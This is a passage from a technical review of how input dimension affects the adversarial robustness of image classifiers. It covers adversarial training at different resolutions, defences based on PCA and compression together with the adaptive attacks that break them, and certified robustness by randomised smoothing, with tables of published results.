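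The kind of data matters too. In a second model, every pixel is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the data it needed to be robust. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

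The paper's other experiments support the general claim that robustness takes more data. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the number of training images increased. The researchers varied the number of images but not their size, so these experiments don't test the √d dependence.

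Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn replied that whenever a robust classifier exists, it can usually be identified without an exponentially large number of examples, given unlimited computation. For the Gaussian task, their general method needs on the order of d examples, so the two results are compatible.

### Training at larger sizes

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three image sizes. They noted the common belief that larger images weaken robustness by giving the attacker more room, and were surprised to find the reverse. Their main proposal was to replace the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth function, which gives both the attack and the training better gradients. They trained with single-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested with 200 steps at the same budget. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean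 accuracy:

| Network | Image width | Clean | Robust | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 69.7% | 42.3% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 299 | 70.9% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 380 | 71.6% | 44.1% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-152 (three times deeper) | 224 | 73.9% | 46.0% | 62.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 (four times wider) | 224 | 73.6% | 45.1% | 61.3% |
| ResNeXt-152 (deeper and wider) | 380 | 78.2% | 51.2% | 65.5% |

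Between 224 and 380 pixels, the input dimension d grew from 150,528 to 433,200 and robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Higher clean accuracy alone would account for about two-thirds of that gain if the attack overturned the same share of correct answers. That share was roughly the same at every size, so by this measure the extra pixels made the network no more vulnerable and at most slightly less so. If photographs followed the Gaussian model, images 1.7 times as wide would have required about 1.7 times as many training images, but the training set was the same.

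The comparison holds the number of weights constant, but a convolutional network does about 2.9 times as much computation on the larger images. Switching to ResNet-152 at 224 pixels increases computation by a similar factor, and it raised robust accuracy by twice as much. The deeper network also gained more with ordinary ReLUs, where robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.9% with larger images and to 39.4% with the deeper network. So higher resolution helps, but extra depth looks like a better use of the same computation.

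Xie and colleagues conjecture that larger images permit stronger attacks during training, which improves robustness, and also let the network learn better features. They did not test the two effects separately. The gain slowed as resolution increased, with 1.5 of the 1.8 points coming by 299 pixels. The remaining 0.3 could easily be chance, since the figures include no measure of how much results vary between separately trained networks.

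### Changing the size only at test time

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared resolutions without any differences in training. They trained networks at 224 pixels with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested the same weights on images between 192 and 384 pixels wide. Each test image showed the same part of the photograph at every resolution. All the networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, where their accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than at 224.

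For one large network, a ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage, they repeated the test at several budgets:

| ℓ∞ budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

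At small perturbation budgets, accuracy under attack was higher with images 320 pixels wide than with images of the training size. At a budget of 8/255, the larger images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Singh and colleagues explain that as the budget grows, the attack strengthens faster at high resolution, and this eventually outweighs the improvement in clean accuracy.

Model size, data and training are identical across each row, which makes this the best-controlled comparison available for ImageNet, but it measures something narrower than the effect of d. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* pointed out that random cropping during training makes objects look larger than they do in ordinary test images. Somewhat larger test images therefore bring objects closer to the size the network learned, which would produce a peak in accuracy just above 224 pixels for reasons unrelated to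 robustness. Improved clean accuracy can't fully explain the results, because testing a small ConvNeXt at 256 pixels left its clean accuracy unchanged but raised its accuracy under attack by 0.8 points.

Part of the gain could come from AutoAttack missing more errors on larger images. To explain its choice of a different test, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution. But the attack evidently still worked well at 320 pixels, given the losses at 8/255.

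Singh and colleagues also tried ℓ2 attacks with a budget that grew as √d. They noted that the growing budget lets the attacker concentrate a larger total change on a few pixels. The budget was 2 at 224 pixels, or about 1.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. Under these attacks, the networks with the modified first stage kept almost the same robust accuracy, even at much higher resolutions.

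These gains are much smaller than those from better training at a fixed size. Singh and colleagues raised the small ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6%, using 224-pixel images throughout, by starting from a network already trained on clean images, distorting the training images more heavily, and training for longer.

### The most robust ImageNet networks

The largest improvement since then came from scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Their model table lists a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% at the usual budget of 4/255. About 85% of its correct answers stay correct under attack, against 74% for the ConvNeXt-B at its training size, so higher clean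 accuracy explains only part of the improvement.

The network trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and only 6.4 million at 336 × 336. More than 99% of its adversarial training therefore used images with a d of 21,168, a sixteenth of the d in the last stage. Evidently, a network can learn most of what it needs for robustness from small images and adapt to large ones with little further training. We can't tell from this result how much the final increase in size contributed, because the model, the training set and the schedule all differ from those of earlier record holders. A smaller transformer trained on the same schedule reached the same clean accuracy and 69.8% accuracy under attack.

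In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a slightly higher accuracy of 71.54% under AutoAttack, which they attribute to synthetic training images and larger models.

Listing the leading networks with their input sizes is a weak way to look for a trend, because the entries are far from independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on the RobustBench leaderboard as of February 2025, and had to treat seven of them as two designs, smaller variants of those designs, and networks built on top of them. Input size also varies little in much of the research. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), for example, trains and tests at 224 × 224 pixels with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

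Comparing the best ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results doesn't isolate the effect of input dimension either, because the CIFAR-10 attacker has twice the perturbation budget. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, which is close to the best ImageNet figures. (Bunzel's list includes an entry with 75.28%, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.)

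Singh and colleagues supply a fairer comparison. They took their ConvNeXt-B, already trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of 8/255, and trained it further on three other datasets at the same budget:

| Dataset | Image width | Classes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.55% | 58.17% |
| Flowers-102 | 224 | 102 | 83.98% | 54.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.83% | 34.24% |
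| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number of classes. The flower photographs have 49 times as many input values, yet the network was far more robust on them. This suggests that image content and the number of classes can easily outweigh the effect of input dimension. It isn't evidence that more pixels make a network more robust, because starting from weights learned on 224-pixel photographs probably helped with the flowers, and the tasks differ in other ways.

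### How robust accuracy can rise while the smallest attack shrinks

These results seem to conflict with those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found that the per-pixel error needed to fool a network fell steeply as resolution increased, even after adversarial training. Both findings can be true because they are based on measurements of different quantities.

Higher resolution can raise robust accuracy even if the attack changes a larger share of the correct answers, because the added detail lets the network classify more images correctly. Robustness measured only on correctly classified images excludes this gain and may fall, since the additional images are probably hard to classify.

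The two measurements also cover different parts of the range of perturbation sizes. MSE90 is the error at which 90% of attacks succeed, so it depends on the most resistant images, while a budget of 4/255 overturns only about a quarter of the ConvNeXt-B's correct answers. For that network, a budget of 2/255 overturned 11.9% of correct answers at 224 pixels and 11.4% at 320, while a budget of 8/255 overturned 59.9% and 63.9%. If the gap keeps widening at larger budgets, the budget that overturns 90% will be smaller at 320 pixels. The network will then appear more robust at 320 pixels than at 224 when measured by accuracy at 4/255, but less robust when measured by something like MSE90. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which networks for large images did better under tiny perturbations and worse under larger ones.

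The studies also differed in training. Xie and colleagues let the training attack change every pixel value by up to 4/255 at each image size, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1 at 224 pixels and 10.3 at 380. In the multi-resolution study, the training attack probably stayed within an ℓ2 norm of 2 at every size, so it became weaker per pixel as the images grew. That study also had only 12,000 training photographs of food, while ImageNet has more than a million. In their 12-class ImageNet test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the per-pixel limit fixed across sizes during PGD training and likewise found that adversarially trained networks could benefit from real detail.

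Xie and colleagues also tested a narrower range of sizes, increasing d by a factor of 2.9, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues increased it by a factor of 39. Nobody has trained ImageNet networks with a fixed ℓ∞ budget over the wider range. Gains in robust accuracy were slowing at 380 pixels, so it remains unclear whether it would eventually fall at larger sizes.

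## Shrinking, compressing or enlarging images as a defence

If a high input dimension d makes networks easier to fool, reducing d before classification should protect them. Engineers have tried shrinking images, keeping only their main directions of variation, and compressing and then rebuilding them. Each method removes some of the changes an attacker might make. How well it protects the network depends on which changes it removes and whether the attacker knows about the defence.

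### What a projection removes

A projection keeps the part of an image that lies along k chosen directions and discards the rest, including any part of a perturbation outside those directions. An attacker who knows about the projection therefore puts the whole perturbation into the retained directions, where it passes through unchanged.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the nearest boundary point is at an ℓ2 distance of |score|/‖w‖. With a projection P in front, the classifier responds only to Pw, the part of its weights in the retained directions. If the projection leaves the clean score unchanged, it multiplies the distance by

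‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖

In the earlier example of two-pixel images whose second pixel copies the first, the classifier had weights of 1.3 and −0.3, and an attacker could bring the score of the image (1, 1) to zero with an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.75. Suppose the system replaces both pixels with their average before classifying the image. The effective weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker needs a perturbation of 1.41, almost twice as large. But if the weights were 0.5 and 0.5 from the start, averaging would not change this distance. And if the label depends on the difference between the two pixels, averaging erases the information the classifier needs.

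An attacker who doesn't know about the averaging would perturb the image along the original weights, and the averaging would cancel much of that perturbation. The attacker would then need a perturbation of length 2.67 to fool the system. A test with this attacker would make the defence look almost twice as strong as it is.

The method of shrinking also matters. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained a separate network for each image size and attacked the resized images directly. If a system instead accepts 256 × 256 photographs and shrinks them itself, the attacker can alter the large version. For 64 × 64 food photographs, 90% of attacks on their adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded within an ℓ2 distance of 1.97. A step in the proof by Shafahi and colleagues implies that averaging 4 × 4 blocks of the larger photograph before passing it to this network would increase that distance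 fourfold, to 7.9. The corresponding distance for the network trained on 256 × 256 photographs was 4.1.

If the system instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, the attacker can alter just the kept pixels, so the distance stays at 1.97. Both methods reduce d from 196,608 to 12,288, but by this estimate averaging nearly doubles the distance and discarding pixels halves it. The estimate assumes that the small-image network works equally well with either method, and it doesn't account for the accuracy lost by shrinking the photographs.

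### Keeping only the principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are called components. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) kept the first k components and trained new classifiers on the reduced images. On MNIST, the first 331 of the 784 components contain 99% of the variance. The experiments used as few as ten.

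They expected the last components to help the attacker most. If a component's standard deviation is a tenth of another's, the classifier must give it ten times the weight for both to influence the score equally. An attacker isn't limited to the natural variation, so a perturbation along that component moves the score ten times as far as one of the same size along the other. Dropping the component removes a direction in which small perturbations have a large effect, and the classifier loses only a little information. The weights of a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST followed this pattern, except that the first component had the largest weight because it separates the classes well.

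The support vector machine here learns its large weights from small but real variation in the images. Because it penalises large weights, it gives no weight to a direction in which the images never vary, whereas neural networks keep leftover random weights in such unused directions.

For the support vector machine, the defence worked well. With 80 components, accuracy on clean digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6%, while the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier on half the digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95. At a fixed perturbation of 0.5, the results depended strongly on what the attacker knew:

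| Classifier and attacker | Digits misclassified after the attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 99% |
| 80 components, attacker knows about the reduction | 19.75% |
| 80 components, attacker does not know | 2% |

The gain was smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With 40 components, clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7%. A Carlini–Wagner attack designed with full knowledge of the defence fooled the network on 29.5% of digits within an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, compared with about 65% without the defence. Fooling it on 90% of digits required a perturbation of 2.16, up from 1.5. The improvement was marginal for a convolutional network.

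Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with the same two-layer design. They trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 components, and measured the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to produce a chosen wrong label. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, needing a perturbation nearly three times as large as the version with all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, and it was less accurate.

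That comparison mixes the effects of the components and the network design, so they ran a second experiment with the design fixed. They projected each digit onto its first components, converted the result back into a 28 × 28 picture, and trained a convolutional network on these pictures. With at least 25 components, this network was 99% accurate but no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original digits.

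Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that PCA removes local information that convolutional layers use, but the 99% accuracy suggests that little useful information was missing. Another possible reason is that a convolution applies the same small grid of weights everywhere, which may already keep it from giving large weights to many of the patterns that PCA discards. Neither team tested these explanations.

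The belief that attacks depend on the last principal components came partly from an earlier finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who used those components to detect adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding on MNIST and traced it to the image border. Border pixels are almost always black in real digits, but an attack changes them slightly. The last 74 components consist mostly of such pixels and contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Even on MNIST, attacks restricted to the first components succeeded and went undetected. Unused directions make some networks easier to attack, but attacks can succeed without using them.

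*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) objects to PCA as a defence for a different reason, arguing that classifiers need detailed information about an image's content and that such a large reduction damages it. It considers dimension reduction better suited to novelty detection, where a network learns what one class looks like and flags everything else. The objection is plausible for photographs. On MNIST, however, 25 components were enough for high accuracy, but the convolutional network still didn't become more robust.

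### Measuring attacks on reduced images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Adversarial Examples*, both enlarged images and reduced their dimension by singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation closely related to PCA. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the hypothesis behind this kind of work is that adversarial examples are easier to generate when images have more dimensions. The survey recommends dimension reduction to isolate and perhaps remove adversarial noise.

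Godfrey and colleagues point out that the decomposition is better understood as lowering the input dimension than as confining the attacker to part of a larger space. If the retained directions are at right angles and have unit length, the smallest attack under the ℓ2 norm is the same size either way, because a perturbation of the reduced image corresponds to a perturbation of the full image with the same ℓ2 norm.

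The same ℓ2 perturbation has 31 times the error per coordinate when the input has 25 components instead of 784 pixels. A classifier with reduced input can therefore look far more robust by this measure even if the attacker needs to change the original picture by the same amount. The survey also mentions that perturbations in high dimensions are difficult to compare using standard norms.

The number of retained directions is even less informative about an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε. Brightening every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. Any projection that retains the uniform-brightness direction leaves this perturbation at full length, even if it retains no other direction. A good defence under this norm therefore requires choosing the directions carefully. In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues addressed this problem with robust low-rank representations, which describe images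 using a small set of directions chosen for robustness.

### JPEG and learned compression

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. This rounding sets many faint patterns to zero, which may also remove a weak perturbation. The decompressed image contains less information but has as many pixels as the original, so the classifier's input dimension stays the same.

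Early results looked promising. In 2017, Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing to help detect attacks by simplifying images, for example by allowing fewer brightness levels. That year, Guo and colleagues argued in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that JPEG compression before classification was a very effective defence.

But rounding also leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues (2018) described a way around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attack runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute returns the image unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation for a compressor that preserves the picture. Defences based on such transformations failed under this adaptive evaluation. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber,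 Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Shin and Song had already made JPEG differentiable in 2017 and bypassed it completely.

Räber and colleagues tested whether newer compressors do better. These are neural networks that learn to encode and rebuild pictures. Some aim only to stay close to the original, while others also aim for realism, so that if compression removes the texture of leaves, the decoder fills in a plausible leaf texture. The team placed several compressors in front of a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training and attacked the combination with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

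| Compressor | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores the compressor | Attack uses the compressor's gradient | Attack uses the gradient of a trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

For JPEG, "the compressor's gradient" means the gradient of a smooth version of JPEG. Results with Hyperprior show how misleading a single attack can be. Hyperprior's own gradient was useless to the attacker, since replacing it with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy. When the attack instead used the gradient of a network that imitated Hyperprior, accuracy fell from 79% to 1%.

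CRDR is a single network with an adjustable level of realism, and raising that level increased accuracy both before and after the attack. Longer attacks reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. After 400 attack steps on 5,000 images, accuracy fell to 19.2% at high realism, 7.7% at low realism and 0.3% for JPEG. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, since 31% of correct answers stayed correct under attack at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism.

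The researchers conclude that realistic reconstructions are inherently more robust and that hidden gradients don't explain the benefit. Their results support the first claim better than the second. At both realism settings, the loss varied about six times as much around an image as it did for the classifier alone, which suggests that the gradient is a poor guide for the attacker. Since the variation was about equal at the two settings, it probably doesn't explain the difference in robustness between them. But a better attack could still lower the robustness at both settings.

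Even at 19%, the defence is much weaker than adversarial training. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B kept 56% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack. Räber and colleagues also combined the two approaches by putting the high-realism compressor in front of 11 leading RobustBench networks, and accuracy fell for all 11.

The same study also examined diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps and can rebuild it realistically. One such defence took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. In a small test with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a PGD attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20%. Thorough attacks on such a defence take a lot of computing time, so a high measured accuracy may partly reflect a limited search for perturbations that fool it.

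### Attacks added after compression

Many real systems, such as social media platforms, compress images before they reach the classifier. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who perturbs the image after compression. When compression is used as a defence, the classifier usually receives C(x + δ), where C is the compressor, x is the image and δ is the perturbation, and compression may remove part of δ. In this attack the classifier receives C(x) + η, so the perturbation η reaches it intact.

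At equal nominal budgets, attacks on compressed images succeeded more often than attacks on uncompressed ones. Six CIFAR-100 networks trained to resist attacks were 37.8% to 53.4% accurate under PGD at 8/255. Compressing the images with JPEG first lowered that accuracy by 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points. For an ordinary ResNet-18 at a budget of 0.02, accuracy was 28.5% without compression, 22.1% after JPEG and 24.3% after PCA.

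Evans and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking region of correct answers around each image. They took 100 correctly classified images and sampled a two-dimensional slice of the input space around each one. As JPEG quality fell, the network classified a smaller share of the slice correctly, and the correct label's average margin over the highest-scoring wrong label shrank.

Part of this effect may be lower accuracy on compressed images, which the networks weren't trained on. On ImageNet, strong JPEG compression alone reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%. The equal-budget comparison doesn't include accuracy on the compressed images before the attack, so we can't tell how many of the extra errors the attack caused.

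Some of the larger gaps also come from unequal attacks. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had 9.7% accuracy under PGD and 1.0% under PGD after JPEG. But under the paper's default settings, the attack on compressed images had a budget of 0.02 and ten steps, while the ordinary attack had a budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) and five steps. On CIFAR-100, the result was reversed for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose accuracy was close to zero under PGD on uncompressed images but 4.7% and 8.9% under PGD after JPEG.

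The paper's mathematical argument also has a gap. It limits how fast the output can change as the image changes, then concludes that the nearest error is at most a certain distance away. Such a limit guarantees that the nearest error is at least that far away, so it can't prove that compression brings errors nearer. The sampled slices do suggest that compression has this effect for these networks.

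Compressing the images after the attack instead of before it helped the defender. A one-step FGSM attack reduced the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked images with JPEG raised it to 45.9%. The attack didn't account for the compression, so the recovery doesn't show how JPEG would perform against an adaptive attack. The experiments also don't test a lower input dimension, because the attacker adds the perturbation η to the decompressed image and can change every pixel, including in directions that the compression had removed.

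### Enlarging the image before classification

Enlargement inside the system gives the network more inputs, but the attacker still controls only the d values of the original image. A random linear classifier shows why this matters. If the system copies every pixel into a b × b block, the classifier has b²d weights, each with variance 1/(b²d). Changing one original pixel changes all of its copies, so its effect on the score is the sum of b² weights. The variance of that sum is

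b² · 1/(b²d) = 1/d

which is the variance of a single weight in a classifier for the original image. Enlargement therefore leaves the typical vulnerability unchanged. In the earlier experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the attacker could alter each copy separately, and vulnerability grew with the enlarged size. The number of values open to the attacker matters here, and the number of inputs to the network does not.

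Any benefit from enlargement must then come from how the system fills in the new pixels. Mustafa and colleagues proposed super-resolution as a defence in 2019. A super-resolution network enlarges an image by adding plausible detail, much as a realistic decompressor does, and this could weaken a perturbation. But an attacker can also compute gradients through the network and search for perturbations that still fool the classifier after enlargement.

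*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines several resolutions of each image, imitating aspects of human vision. A fine-grained perturbation may vanish from the coarse versions and so fail to mislead a network that uses them all. But a perturbation that varies smoothly across the image appears in every version, and all the versions depend on the same d values. Räber and colleagues cite a later re-evaluation of the defence by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that such models can be broken.

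### Whether fewer dimensions explain the gains

If a classifier's weights are spread evenly over all d directions, a projection onto k of them should make the smallest attack √(d/k) times as large, the same factor as for an attacker confined to a random subspace. The measured gains on MNIST don't follow this rule:

| Classifier | Components kept | Predicted gain, √(784/k) | Measured gain in ℓ2 distance |
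|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 80 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Two hidden layers, untargeted attack | 40 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Two hidden layers, targeted attack | 25 | 5.6 | nearly 3 |
| Convolutional network, targeted attack | 25 | 5.6 | none |

The measurements aren't strictly comparable, since the first is for half the digits, the second is for 90% of them, and the others are averages. Retraining also gives each reduced classifier new weights. Even so, the largest gain came from the mildest reduction, and the same 25 components that helped one network had no effect on another. How the classifier uses the discarded directions seems to matter more than how many there are.

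Bhagoji and colleagues have more direct evidence for this from a method they call anti-whitening. It rescales each component according to its variance and then trains the classifier on the result, without dropping any component that varies. If component i has variance λ_i, the method multiplies it by λ_i^(c/2), where c sets the strength. For a support vector machine, this is equivalent to keeping the original images and changing the penalty on the weights to

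w₁²/λ₁^c + w₂²/λ₂^c + … + w_d²/λ_d^c

With c = 2, a component with a tenth of the variance incurs 100 times the penalty for the same weight. The classifier can still use that component, but only if the benefit outweighs the penalty. PCA corresponds to an infinite penalty on every component after the first k.

On the two-layer MNIST network, anti-whitening worked at least as well as PCA overall. A one-step attack of ℓ2 size 1.5 fooled the undefended network on 72.4% of digits, compared with 39.2% when the network used 40 principal components and 34.4% when it used anti-whitening. At size 1.0, the two defences were almost equal, at 16.7% and 17.1%. Anti-whitening also reduced clean accuracy less, to 97.3% compared with 96.7% for PCA. A stronger attack might narrow these gaps, but in this test, giving low-variance components smaller weights helped the network as much as removing 744 of its 784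 dimensions.

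## Robustness guarantees obtained by adding random noise

Accuracy measured under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. Certified defences avoid this problem with a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance changes the label. Most proofs of this kind become impractical for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described a proof that works for networks of any size. It relies on classifiers withstanding random noise much better than adversarial changes.

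### From votes to a radius

Randomised smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the image. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier gives most often to such noisy copies. Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
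2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit s on the label's true share of the votes, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If s is above one half, return the label with a certified ℓ2 radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of the bell curve into standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(s) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can then change the smoothed classifier's label, apart from the 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading.

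The input dimension d does not appear in the formula. To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. Of all base classifiers that give the label a share s of the votes around the original image, the one that loses the most votes after the move is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only noise along δ can carry a copy across that boundary, and Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ along every direction, whatever the number of directions. The label therefore keeps at least a share

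Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

of the votes. In the example, at least 75% remain after a move of 0.3, and the share reaches one half at 0.64.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet crop, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, about 300 times the certified radius. Ordinary networks classify such noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys information about the class.

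Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| Images | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
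| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit s is only 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

### Where the input dimension returns

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every input value at once, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the input dimension. For an ImageNet crop, the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ changes of less than half a brightness level.

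Perhaps noise with a different distribution could do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that it can't do much better if the noise is independent at each value, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution everywhere. For ℓp norms with p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is at most

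σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · ( 1/√(1 − s₁) + 1/√s₂ )

where s₁ and s₂ are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and s₁ is at least one half. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d. For ℓ∞ attacks the radius shrinks as 1/√d. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed change per value, in brightness levels, is:

| Images | √d | Guarantee with Gaussian noise | Upper limit for any such noise |
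|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet crop | 388 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d, so the threshold can be only a small multiple of σ√d away from the noise-free total. An attacker who shifts every value by ε moves the total by εd, so an ε of order σ/√d is enough to cross the threshold.

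Uniform noise gives much weaker guarantees than Gaussian noise. If the noise added to each input value is uniform between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, however one-sided the vote. At σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.003 of a brightness level on an ImageNet crop. The ℓ2 radius also shrinks, as 1/√d, so the earlier formula doesn't depend on d because the noise is Gaussian, not because of smoothing in general.

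Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independent noise. They proved that any noise that guarantees an ℓp radius of ε for every base classifier, at a given gap between the two leading vote shares, must have a variance of at least the order of

ε² · d^(1 − 2/p)

at 99% of the pixel values. For ℓ∞ attacks, the standard deviation must therefore grow as √d. The proof uses at least d/2 directions at right angles to one another, each of which an attacker can follow by changing many values by ε at once. The noise has to hide a long ℓ2 step in every one of them, so it must be widely spread in all of them.

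The rate matters more than the constants here. To certify a change of 4/255 on an ImageNet crop with the same vote shares, Gaussian noise needs a σ of 4.7, almost five times the brightness range. Kumar and colleagues' bound requires at least 2.7 for independent noise. Blum and colleagues' general bound requires an average of about 0.12, but they didn't try to optimise its constants.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) finds a similar limit for methods that use only the label counts. When the input dimension d is large, these methods can't achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius on the order of 1/√d.

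### Why larger images can tolerate stronger noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so averaging them removes much of the added noise. Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of a hummingbird. With σ = 0.5, the bird was easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56. This weakens Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the required noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in a high-dimensional image, which would be true if each pixel's information were separate.

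For an image enlarged by copying, the benefit has an exact size. Suppose that a smoothed classifier works on small images with noise σ. For images enlarged b-fold on each side, use noise of bσ and average each b × b block before passing the image to the same base classifier. The average of b² independent noise values has a standard deviation of

bσ / √(b²) = σ

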